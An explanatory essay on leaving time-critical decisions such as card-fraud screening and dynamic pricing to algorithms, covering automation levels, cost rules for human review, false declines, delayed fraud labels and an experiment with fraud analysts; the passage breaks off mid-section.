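# Leaving time-critical decisions to algorithms: dynamic pricing, fraud detection and the loss of interpretability

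## Terms and a simple model for leaving a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to choose an action and carry it out before any person has looked at the case. Banks, airlines, retailers, share traders and public agencies use it, mostly for decisions that are frequent, similar and urgent. For example, a traveller might try to pay by card in a restaurant abroad and have the payment refused about a second later, though nobody at the bank has seen it. That evening, the traveller might find that a flight home that cost $140 in the morning now costs $175, because the airline's software raised the fare after a run of afternoon bookings.

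In both cases an algorithm decided and acted without a person approving the individual decision beforehand. This is *full delegation*. The opposite is to have a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve each decision, or can veto it, before it takes effect. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the algorithm's decision with their own.

If the traveller was the rightful owner of the card, the refusal was a *false decline*, a legitimate payment refused as suspected fraud. The new fare is an instance of *dynamic pricing*, in which a seller changes a price over time as demand, supply or rivals' prices change. If the airline had set the fare using data about this traveller, it would have been *personalised pricing*, which critics call surveillance pricing. Each algorithm has an *objective function*, the quantity its owner sets it to maximise or minimise. The bank's might be expected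 fraud loss, and the airline's might be profit. An *incomplete objective* leaves out something that the owner or the people affected care about, such as the embarrassment of a guest who cannot pay for dinner. The *cost of delay* is what someone loses while a decision waits for a person.

The traveller may also want to know why. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its output. People cannot follow the workings of a *black-box model*, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. For such a model the bank can at best offer a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces afterwards to account for the output.

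### Where the person loses the last word

A clerk and a program can divide the work of a decision in many ways, from the clerk doing everything to the program doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank ordered these arrangements on a ten-level scale in 1978. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines share control, uses a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992.

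| Level | What the computer does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Person |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer, unless a veto comes in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer |
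| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the program so determines | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Computer |

Inagaki puts the break between levels 5 and 6, because a level 5 system acts only if the person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. One of his examples is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and takes over the controls if the pilot does not respond. A person with a veto still counts as a human in the loop on the definition above, so full delegation begins at level 7. But when a decision is due in half a second, nobody has time to veto it, and a system described in its manual as level 6 runs at level 7 in practice.

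A single system can also have several levels of automation, because gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions. A committee of the US National Research Council, debating air traffic control, favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to keep most of the decisions. For the refused card payment, all four functions run without a person.

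No single level of automation is best on every measure. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant at automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

### The conditions for full delegation

The scale orders the arrangements but gives no criteria for choosing among them. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019), a management research paper, approaches that choice by comparing people and algorithms on five factors: the specificity of the search space (how exactly one can say beforehand what would count as an option), the interpretability of the process and its outcome, the number of alternatives, the speed required, and replicability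 (whether the same inputs would give the same decision again).

They then describe three structures. In full delegation, the algorithm makes the decision alone. In a hybrid, sequential structure, the algorithm and a person work in turn. For example, an algorithm cuts a long list of job applicants to ten and a manager picks among them, or a manager names a few candidates and the algorithm evaluates them. In an aggregated structure, people and algorithms each reach a view, and a rule such as majority voting or a weighted average combines the two. *A Contingent Approach to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Carpanese, 2025), a master's thesis that works through the framework, repeats their example of an aggregated structure, in which the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm named VITAL what amounted to a seat on its board.

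Carpanese also quotes the conditions that Shrestha and colleagues set for full delegation. It suits decisions where the search space is specific and restricted, accurate prediction matters more than interpretability, there are many alternatives, speed is critical and replicable outcomes are desirable. She gives dynamic pricing and fraud detection as examples and writes that a firm can define the objective function accurately in these cases.

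The fare fits these conditions well, since an airline has many possible prices across its flights and must revisit them all day. The card payment fits less well. The bank can only approve or refuse it, so the reason for leaving the choice to software must be speed rather than the number of alternatives. The condition on interpretability raises a different problem, because the bank may value accuracy above reasons while the person at the restaurant table does not. The list also omits the size of the loss when a decision goes wrong, so a $5 coffee and a $50,000 transfer can score the same on all five factors.

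### A rule with numbers in it

A comparison of expected costs fills that gap. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *h* the error rate that remains when a person reviews the machine's decisions, *L* the loss from one error, *c* the cost of a review and *D* the cost of the delay that the review brings. Delegation is the cheaper course when

(*m* − *h*) × *L* < *c* + *D*

The left side is what a review saves on average, and the right side is what it costs. Suppose the machine errs in 2% of cases, review brings that down to 1%, and a review costs $3. If an error costs $100, the review saves 1% of $100, or $1. That is less than $3 even without counting the delay, so the owner should delegate. If an error costs $10,000, the review saves $100, and the owner should keep the human reviewer unless the delay costs more than $97. If delay costs nothing, review and delegation break even when an error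 costs $300.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads entries from financial documents, uses nearly the same rule, without the delay term. It applies the rule to each entry separately. If *q* is the probability that the software has read an entry correctly, review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*. With the figures above, a $100 entry should go to a person only if the software's chance of being right is below 96%, and a $10,000 entry only if it is below 98.97%. Using a single confidence threshold for all entries is therefore wasteful. If the loss from an error would be less than about $3.03, even an entry that is certainly wrong is not worth reviewing.

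The bank can then decide which payments to delegate, rather than whether to delegate them all. A model with an average error rate of 2% may be almost certain about most payments and close to guessing on a few. The bank can leave the first kind to the software and send the second to a person, if time allows. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which develops such a rule for an environmental application, assigns separate costs to false alarms and misses. For a bank, a false alarm carries the cost of declining a legitimate payment, and a miss costs the stolen sum, so two equally doubtful payments can justify different treatment. If reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, the cheapest policy is to send them those with the largest expected saving, and each additional review then saves less than the one before. The reviewers must also be more accurate than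 the model on the cases they receive, and higher accuracy across all payments does not guarantee this.

Delegation is easier to justify when the rule covers only one kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a balance of how far the agent's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with any problem that might arise requires nearly perfect agreement in values and complete trust in its beliefs. Handing over one specific problem can be rational despite a considerable mismatch in values, if the agent is accurate enough or can do things that the person cannot. Answering a payment request within a second is plausibly one of those things.

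### What the rule hides

The rule adds up losses as though one party bore them all. Suppose a public agency's software wrongly stops a benefit. The family loses $10,000, and the agency spends $100 handling the complaint. If the agency enters its own loss as *L*, the review is worth $1 and the agency delegates the decision. If it enters the family's loss, the same review is worth $100 and the agency keeps its caseworker. The result depends on whose loss is entered, and the party that chooses the figure is usually the one that pays for the reviewers. *D* also depends on whose loss is counted, since a shop, its customer and the bank lose different amounts while a payment waits.

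Repeated errors are harder to fit into the rule. Ten thousand decisions at an error rate of 2% produce about 200 errors. If they are scattered over a month, the firm has 200 separate complaints. If one faulty update causes them all within a minute, they may ruin the firm before anyone can stop the program, which is roughly the danger that the American broker Knight Capital faced in 2012. The rule treats both cases the same because the expected number of errors is the same. A person reviewing the cases one at a time would have some chance of noticing the pattern early, a benefit of review that (*m* − *h*) × *L* does not include.

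*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists correlated errors, queues, differences in skill between reviewers and mistakes introduced by the review itself as things a practical version might have to include. Queues make *D* vary. If 500 cases arrive at once for five reviewers, the last customer waits for a hundred reviews to finish. *h* also varies, since reviewers may put in less effort once they find the machine is usually right.

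Even *m* can be out of date. A bank often learns that it approved a fraudulent payment only when the cardholder reads the statement. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examines policies that permit automatic decisions only while recent enough audits support a limit on the risk. On Elliptic++, a public collection of Bitcoin transactions, with an audit rate of 20%, the automated share fell from 75.3% with immediate audit results to 42.4% with results seven periods late. On a set of card payments with an audit rate of 10%, the availability of the certificate that permits automation fell from 25.4% to 2.9% over the same range of delays. These are tests on stored data, and the figures depend on the audit rates and risk limits that the researchers chose. Still, they point to a problem with letting software decide within a second, because its owner may have last measured its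 error rate weeks earlier.

### What a clear objective requires

So far we have taken the loss *L* as given. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) ask how a decision-maker comes to know it. They split a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction estimates the state of the world, for instance that a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Judgment, in their sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each state.

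Their example is a card payment. A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent would need very little judgment, because it would only have to know that approving legitimate payments and refusing fraudulent ones is better than the reverse. Under uncertainty, it also needs to know the size of the losses. Approving a $100 payment with a 30% chance of fraud carries an expected loss of $30. If a false decline costs $20, refusing the payment carries an expected loss of 70% of $20, or $14, so the bank should refuse. If a false decline costs $60, the expected loss from refusing is $42, so the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, and a better fraud model would not show which of the two costs is right.

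Judgment takes time, and the model of Agrawal and colleagues puts a price on it. A safe action pays *S* for certain. A risky action pays a larger sum *R* with probability *v*, and otherwise a sum smaller than *S*. A period of thought reveals the payoff of the risky action with probability λ; if it does not, the decision-maker can think for another period, but every period of waiting shrinks the eventual payoff to a fraction δ of its value. Once a prediction has settled which state of the world holds, thinking before acting is worth

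λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ) × (*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*)

The bracket is the average payoff from knowing which action is better, and the fraction in front discounts it for the time taken to find out. Suppose *S* is 100, *R* is 200, *v* is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, and the bad outcome of the risky action pays 50, so that without further thought the safe action is the better bet. The bracket is then 120. When δ is 0.9, waiting loses little value, and thinking first is worth about 109, which is more than the 100 from the safe action. When δ is 0.6, thinking first is worth about 86, and the decision-maker does better to take the safe action at once. The two choices are worth the same when δ is 0.8, which means each period of waiting loses a fifth of the value.

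Automation lets a firm avoid weighing each decision as it arises. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a firm can automate a decision when someone already knows the best action for each state and can write it into the machine. The bank weighs false declines against fraud once, in advance, and the software applies the result to each payment. They also speculate, contrary to the usual view that people should handle hard cases, that machines may take the rarest situations as well as the common ones. Experience has shown what to do in common situations, while in the rarest nobody knows what to do, so a standard default serves as well as anything. People would then keep the situations in between, which are too uncommon for anyone to have worked out a rule but predictable enough that thought would help.

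This model assumes that the written payoffs are the right ones. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty from incompleteness. Uncertainty can be measured. For example, a tracking system can estimate a missile's position with a margin of error and use that margin in its calculations. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, which produces an unquantified bias. One of the paper's examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

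In the rule above, uncertainty is in the error rates and incompleteness is mostly in *L*. More data will reduce the number of legitimate payments that a bank refuses, but no amount of data on fraud will make its software allow for the stranded traveller if the objective function counts only stolen money. An airline's program may likewise find the fare that brings in the most revenue today but leave out the customers who feel cheated and book elsewhere next year. Carpanese's remark that firms can define the objective accurately in pricing and fraud detection is true of what the firm has chosen to measure, but people disagree about whether that covers what matters in prices and payments.

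Doshi-Velez and Kim also trace the need for explanation to incompleteness. A person who can follow the reasons has a chance of seeing what the objective left out. They hold that a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The last fits poorly if the examples are meant to show systems working without people, because Inagaki places airliner collision avoidance at level 4: pilots receive advice to climb, have five seconds to begin, and may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong.

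A bank would argue that its fraud model meets the second condition, and the argument has some merit, given how many payments such a model handles. But validation tests a model against recorded outcomes. If nobody records false declines, years of successful operation provide little evidence about them.

How much interpretability an outsider should demand then depends on how far the owner's objective differs from everyone else's. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a principal, such as a regulator, who oversees an agent, such as a lender, and can learn only a limited amount about the agent's black-box model. They find that restricting the agent to models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient as long as the two parties' interests are not too misaligned and the best available model is sufficiently complex. Audits can do better, but how much better depends on the audit tool's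 design. The result does not rule out a ban on black boxes where the two parties' interests differ greatly.

### A cost of delay that rises by the second

Inagaki's analysis of a rejected take-off shows what happens when the consequences of delay change while the decision is still open. An engine fails as an airliner accelerates along the runway. The standard rule depends on V1, the take-off decision speed, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should abort if the aircraft is below V1, and should take off and make an emergency landing if it has reached V1. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping and pull back the throttles.

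In Inagaki's model, the sensor can raise a false alarm, and the pilot can misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike may produce much the same symptoms as a failed engine. The pilot may also hesitate, unable to tell whether the alert is true. Wrong decisions and late ones both cause losses, which vary with the situation. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority throughout. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

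As the aircraft gains speed, the cost of delay *D* rises, because an aircraft that starts to stop late may run out of runway. The error rate under human control, *h*, presumably rises too, because the pilot has less time to understand the alert. The simple delegation rule treats *D* and *h* as independent, but under time pressure, hurrying to keep *D* low raises *h*. Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids for pilots, wrote in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they most need it, and that someone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task alone.

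Inagaki also worked out what it would take to leave the pilot in charge at all speeds. The cockpit display would have to show "Go" or "Abort" directly, because a message that an engine has failed means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. In experiments he then ran with Takae and Moray, the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they could be when authority passed between person and computer.

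## Card fraud: approving or declining a payment in under a second

A bank has less time to approve or decline a card payment than Inagaki's pilot has to reject a take-off, though far less depends on each decision. Suppose the traveller in the restaurant abroad owes $200 for dinner. When the card touches the terminal, the terminal sends an *authorisation request* with the card's details, the amount and the merchant. The request goes to the restaurant's payment company, then to a card network such as Visa, and then to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the traveller the card. The issuer's software checks that the account is open and holds enough money, estimates the risk of fraud, and sends an answer back along the same route before any money moves.

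The estimate of risk starts from *features*, quantities that software computes from the request and the card's history. Visa computes many of them while the request crosses its network, and gives the issuer a risk score to use in its decision. The trade publication PaymentsJournal lists examples such as whether the purchase is in a shop or online, whether the card is contactless or has a chip, whether the cardholder has bought from that shop before, the time of day and the amount. Location matters too. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* that card payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area had a fraud rate about seventeen times that of domestic payments, so an honest traveller looks riskier abroad than at home.

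Computing the score takes up very little of the second. Visa's *Intelligent transaction security*, a product page, reports that the system evaluates more than 500 attributes in about a millisecond. Visa says elsewhere that the system scores 65,000 transactions a second and draws on two years of account history. A separate Visa score, meant to catch criminals who test stolen card numbers in bulk, takes 20 milliseconds, according to Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article sponsored by Visa. These are the seller's own figures and cover only the scoring step. Carrying messages between the companies and running the issuer's own checks presumably take up most of the rest of the second. If the issuer does not answer in time, the network can answer for it under rules the issuer has set beforehand.

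The time limit also restricts how complex the model can be. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) says that researchers often overlook latency, although complicated features and models delay every payment when authorisation has to wait for the fraud check. They also put more load on the databases that process the payments. A feature such as the number of purchases in the past hour is useful only if the software can look it up almost at once.

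### Asking for more proof

The issuer's software compares the payment's score with two thresholds. It approves payments below the lower one and declines those above the upper one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* describes this arrangement with an analyst handling the cases in between. An analyst has no time to step in during a payment, so the software can only ask the customer for a PIN, a fingerprint or a confirmation in the bank's app.

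EEA law requires such a check, called *strong customer authentication*, for electronic payments by default, but allows exemptions. Under one exemption, a payment company with a low enough fraud rate may skip the check on a remote payment of up to €500 if its risk-analysis algorithm rates the payment as low-risk. The company is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. The EBA and ECB report that in 2024 this exemption accounted for about 29% of remote card payments made without strong authentication.

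Fraud made up 0.08% to 0.09% of the value of these exempted payments, close to the 0.091% for remote card payments as a whole. This comparison does not isolate how well the software picked out safe payments, because many of the other remote payments were protected by an extra check. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it.

### The value of an annoyed customer

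The comparison of expected losses in the previous section also gives the bank a threshold for declining. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the loss from approving a fraud, and *m* the cost of a false decline. Declining is cheaper when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*m*, which rearranges to

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *A*)

For the $200 dinner, a false decline that costs $10 gives a threshold of 4.8%. One that costs $40 gives 16.7%.

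To choose between them, the bank could try to calculate *m*. On a debit card, the immediate loss is small. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that in 2023 large issuers earned an average fee of about $0.22 per payment on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. If *m* were only that fee, the threshold would be 0.11%, and the bank would decline a dinner payment with a one-in-900 chance of being fraudulent. Nearly all of *m* must therefore come from the risk that the customer stops using the card, and the traveller's embarrassment counts only to the extent that it adds to that risk. For a customer worth $400 to the bank, *m* is $40 if one in ten such customers leaves after a false decline, and $10 if one in forty does.

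Like *m*, *A* has no settled value. Issuers bore 28.3% of the losses from US debit card fraud in 2023, while merchants bore 49.9% and cardholders 21.8%. An issuer that expects to bear 28.3% of a $200 fraud has about $57 at stake, which raises its threshold from 4.8% to 15% when *m* is $10. It would then approve payments that the merchant and the cardholder might want it to decline. But a thief whose first purchase succeeds will probably try a second, so the loss from approving a payment can exceed the amount of that payment.

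As with the entries in financial documents, the threshold should depend on the amount. With *m* at $10, the threshold should be 67% for a $5 coffee and 0.5% for a $2,000 laptop.

All of this assumes that *p* is a true probability, but a fraud model's raw score often is not. Because fraud is rare, developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. If only 0.1% of real payments are fraudulent, a score of 98% from such a model corresponds to a real probability of about 4.7%. That is just under the 4.8% threshold, so the payment should be approved despite its high score.

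Asking for proof makes the choice of *m* less important. Suppose asking a legitimate customer costs $2 on average, because a few give up, and 20% of thieves pass the check. For the $200 dinner, asking is cheaper than approving once *p* exceeds about 1.2%, whatever a false decline costs. Declining becomes cheapest when *p* exceeds 16.7% if *m* is $10, or 48.7% if *m* is $40. The bank's uncertainty about *m* then affects only the few payments with *p* between those two thresholds. For a traveller whose phone has no signal, though, the request for proof may amount to a refusal.

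### One million payments

Most of the payments a model flags as fraud can be legitimate even when it classifies nearly all payments correctly. If 1,000 of a day's million payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments will flag 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 legitimate ones. Only about one in seven of the 5,795 flagged payments is fraudulent.

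If the bank declines every payment the model flags, and each fraud would have cost it $200, it prevents $160,000 of losses a day. If *m*, the cost of a false decline, is $10, the false declines cost $49,950 and the model saves the bank about $110,000 a day. If *m* is $40, they cost $199,800, and the bank would have done better to approve all one million payments. The break-even point is about $32. At $40 the bank should raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer payments, but it needs to know *m* to make that decision.

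Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each takes 483 hours, or about 60 people working an eight-hour day. At $36 an hour, each review costs $3 and the whole day's reviews cost about $17,400, less than two cents for each of the million payments. The bank would willingly pay that if analysts could tell most of the false alarms from the frauds, but the wait makes manual review impractical. Even if a reviewer were free immediately, the diner would wait five minutes with a card in the terminal, and the wait would be much longer at busy hours. In the rule from the previous section, the deciding term here is *D* rather than *c*.

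A fraud rate of 0.1% is close to the 0.12% that Hello Banker, summarising the Federal Reserve's data, gives for US debit payments on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. European rates are lower. The EBA and ECB counted about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion made with EEA cards in 2024, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments and 0.003% for payments in person. The table applies the same hypothetical model to each rate.

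| Payments | Share fraudulent | Frauds caught per million | False declines per million | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1% | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| US debit, Visa-type networks, 2023 | 0.12% | 960 | 4,994 | 16.1% |
| EEA cards, remote, 2024 | 0.068% | 544 | 4,997 | 9.8% |
| EEA cards, all, 2024 | 0.015% | 120 | 4,999 | 2.3% |
| EEA cards, in person, 2024 | 0.003% | 24 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

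At the in-person rate, 199 of every 200 refusals would be mistakes, which is one reason to demand far stronger evidence before refusing a card at a till than online. The table somewhat overstates the share of mistaken refusals, because the official rates count only frauds that got past the banks' existing checks. If those checks stop 80% of attempts, a recorded rate of 0.015% means an attempted rate of about 0.075%.

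### What the official figures count

Fraud accounted for 0.033% of the value of EEA card payments in 2024, about €1.3 billion. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, compared with €36 for card payments generally. Remote payments made up 18% of card payments by number but 83% of card fraud by value. The number of euro-area card fraud cases in the first half of 2025 was close to that of a year earlier, while card fraud in Cyprus rose by 30%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

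US fraud rates are several times higher. The Federal Reserve put fraud at 0.176% of the value of debit payments at large issuers in 2023, almost unchanged from 0.175% in 2021. The gap is widest in shops. In *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2026) calculated an in-person rate of 0.142% on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, compared with 0.007% in the EEA and 0.010% in Australia. The comparison is rough because only the US figures exclude credit cards, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference from the EEA. Hayashi also found that losses borne by US cardholders kept rising as a share of payment value, both in shops and online.

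These statistics cover fraud in payments that banks approved and give much less information about false declines, the legitimate payments that banks refused. The Federal Reserve's payment counts exclude denials, and the European fraud rates also cover payments that went through. Estimates of false declines have to come from the industry. Datos Insights, a consultancy, estimates that they cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025 and will cost $297 billion by 2029. In a passage on the harm from failed payments, it also says that a third of financial institutions have lost between 2% and 5% of their customers. Datos gives these figures while promoting a report on how issuers can approve more payments. If the $213 billion is the full value of the refused purchases, it overstates the loss because, as Datos notes, many refused customers pay with another card.

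Counts of all declined payments are a poor substitute for counts of false declines. *Declined card transactions*, a study of online card payments in the EEA and the UK, found that 10% of domestic payments and 18% of cross-border ones failed, worth €60 billion a year. But that total includes technical faults and justified refusals as well as suspected fraud, so it gives only a loose upper limit on false declines for online purchases.

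### Labels that come late or never

Even the bank would struggle to supply the missing number. To measure or retrain its model, it needs a *label* for each payment, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent. A common label for online purchases is the *chargeback*, in which the issuer returns the money to a cardholder who has disputed a payment. Because a chargeback happens only after the cardholder disputes the payment, a model trained on chargebacks misses the newest kinds of fraud (*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, 2018).

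*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a similar delay in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud. The bank can use these later transactions to review a payment that its software approved in under a second. This review can take longer because no customer is waiting, and it can still lead the bank to block the card before the thief spends more.

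Banks get some labels sooner, when investigators check an alert and report whether the payment was fraudulent. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one model on this quick feedback and another on the delayed labels, then takes a weighted average of their scores. The quick feedback helps the system keep up as criminals change their methods, but it covers only payments the system has already flagged as suspicious.

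A declined payment is worse than a late label, because the purchase never happens and no chargeback can follow. In the example of a million payments, the bank will eventually learn of the 200 frauds it approved, but chargebacks won't show whether 800 of its 5,795 refusals were justified, or 80. Some customers will complain, and others will use a different card and say nothing. If the bank records every refusal as a fraud, its next model will be trained to repeat the current one's mistakes. Visa credits its scoring with preventing $28 billion of fraud a year, but any such figure depends on an assumption about how many of the refused payments were fraudulent.

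*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) formally distinguishes labels that are merely late from labels that arrive selectively. The measured error rate is out of date but otherwise sound if the delay depends on neither the model's decision nor whether the payment was fraudulent. If the model's decision determines which labels arrive, the measured rate is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it.

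*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that no procedure can certify the current error rate of automated payment decisions from the records alone. Labels showing which of the latest payments were fraudulent have not yet arrived, so the existing records are consistent with all of those decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. To certify the error rate, the bank has to assume something about how fast fraud changes.

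It proposes making up for the missing labels by auditing a random sample, including payments that the software would have handled alone. For declined payments, one way to do this is to let a few through. If the bank approved a random 1% of its 5,795 flagged payments, it would approve about 58, of which about eight would be frauds costing $1,600 in all. The bank would then learn roughly how many of its refusals are mistakes, which is the one number missing from the threshold debate. Over a month, $1,600 seems a modest price for that, although a bank may find it awkward to explain to a customer why it approved a payment it believed to be theft.

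Audits also use up staff time that automation was meant to save. On IEEE-CIS, a public collection of online payments, the study's policy automated 84.4% of cases on the assumption that fraud patterns held steady. People still had a workload equal to 24.1% of all cases, because they had to carry out audits as well as review the cases that were not automated. Too few audits delayed the start of automation, and too many eventually raised the workload. The study simulated the audits on stored data in which every payment was already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, whereas a bank does not have this information for every payment it declines.

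### Models pre-trained on payment histories

Since 2025, payment companies have announced models that learn mostly without fraud labels. In *pre-training*, a model learns from very large payment histories by filling in hidden entries or predicting the next payment. Developers then use a much smaller set of labelled cases to adapt it to a task such as fraud detection. Language models are trained in a similar way, using words instead of payments.

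*CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, describes two large models trained on financial records. PRAGMA has up to a billion parameters and was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. Visa's TREASURE was trained on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one. Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, announced a model in 2025 that it says was trained on tens of billions of transactions.

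The companies report large gains. Stripe says its model raised detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%, which PYMNTS's *Stripe Calls Out ‘Giant Leap’ Into Stablecoins and AI* gives as a rise from 59% to 97%. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports that Visa's model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over production systems, and *TransactionGPT* (2025), from Visa's research group, reports a significant improvement over a competitive production model. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payments company Ant International, reports that adapting an existing model to a new line of business improved its business metric by 34.5% over training the same design from scratch. This result is the most relevant to the shortage of labels, since a new line of business has few of its own.

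All of these figures come from the companies that built the models. A relative gain is also hard to interpret without its starting point: 111% could mean a rise from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%. Stripe's result concerns attacks in which automated tools rapidly try large numbers of cards. These attacks leave a pattern across many payments, unlike a single stolen card used in a restaurant. Making a model larger also does not improve every prediction. *CADENCE* notes that PRAGMA's ability to predict whether a subscription payment would recur barely changed across a hundredfold increase in model size.

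The false-alarm rate matters more to the traveller than the detection rate. If the model in the million-payment example caught 97% of frauds instead of 80%, with the same number of false alarms, the share of its flags that were fraud would rise only from 13.8% to 16.3%. Halving the false alarms while still catching 80% would raise it to 24.3%. The headline figures from Stripe and Visa's researchers describe detection. Visa markets a separate deep-learning product as a way for issuers to approve more online payments, so the companies know that refusals cost money. But pre-training cannot show whether a payment the bank refused last month was legitimate.

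### When a program does the shopping

AI agents that choose and pay for goods on a person's behalf would make the features these models use less reliable. An agent may buy at three in the morning from a shop its owner has never used, and may complete several orders in a few seconds. Many of these signs also suggest a thief using an automated tool, so a model trained on human shoppers could refuse many legitimate purchases by agents. If the bank loosened its thresholds to approve them, thieves would have a reason to imitate agents.

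It is harder to ask a cardholder for more proof of identity when a software agent is paying while they sleep. An alternative is to check the cardholder once, when they give the agent permission to spend, and to limit the amount and the kind of shop. Europe already does something similar for *merchant-initiated transactions*, such as a bill that a company charges under an earlier agreement, by requiring strong authentication when the customer grants permission. In 2024, fraud accounted for 0.12% to 0.15% of the value of such remote card payments made without a fresh check, a higher share than for remote card payments overall. An agent with a similar permission would also choose among sellers, which gives fraudsters more to exploit.

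Fraud labels would also become less clear. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong weekend and its owner disputes the charge. Nobody stole the card, and the owner authorised the agent but not this purchase. If the bank records the chargeback as fraud, its model will learn to treat misunderstood instructions as theft.

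## What human reviewers add: experiments in fraud review and pricing

An online shop has more time than a bank to decide on a payment because it can hold a doubtful order for a few minutes before shipping it. One large internet retailer uses a model to score every order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. Its software approves orders below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts review the rest. Whether their review is worthwhile depends on *h* in the delegation rule, the error rate that remains after a person has checked the machine. Researchers have seldom measured *h* with professional reviewers doing their usual job, but two experiments with this retailer's orders came close to doing so.

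### The same three analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 of the retailer's past orders, all from the doubtful middle range. The researchers, who work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, already knew which orders were fraudulent. For 200 orders, the analysts saw only the details of the purchase, such as the shipping address and billing email. For another 200, they also saw the model's score. For the remaining 900, they saw the score and a post-hoc explanation listing the six features that had moved it most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three common methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) each produced the explanations for 300 of these orders.

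The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With the purchase details alone, they took 59.5 seconds per order and judged 62.0% of orders correctly. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds and judged 51.0% correctly. The researchers had chosen a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Accuracy with explanations was between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

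The sample contained far more fraud than the retailer's analysts normally see, which weakens the case these figures make for hiding the score from them. Half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the orders they ordinarily review, so in their usual work they are right to approve most orders. When they could see the score, they approved roughly three-quarters of the orders in the experiment. That habit alone would make them miss many frauds in this sample.

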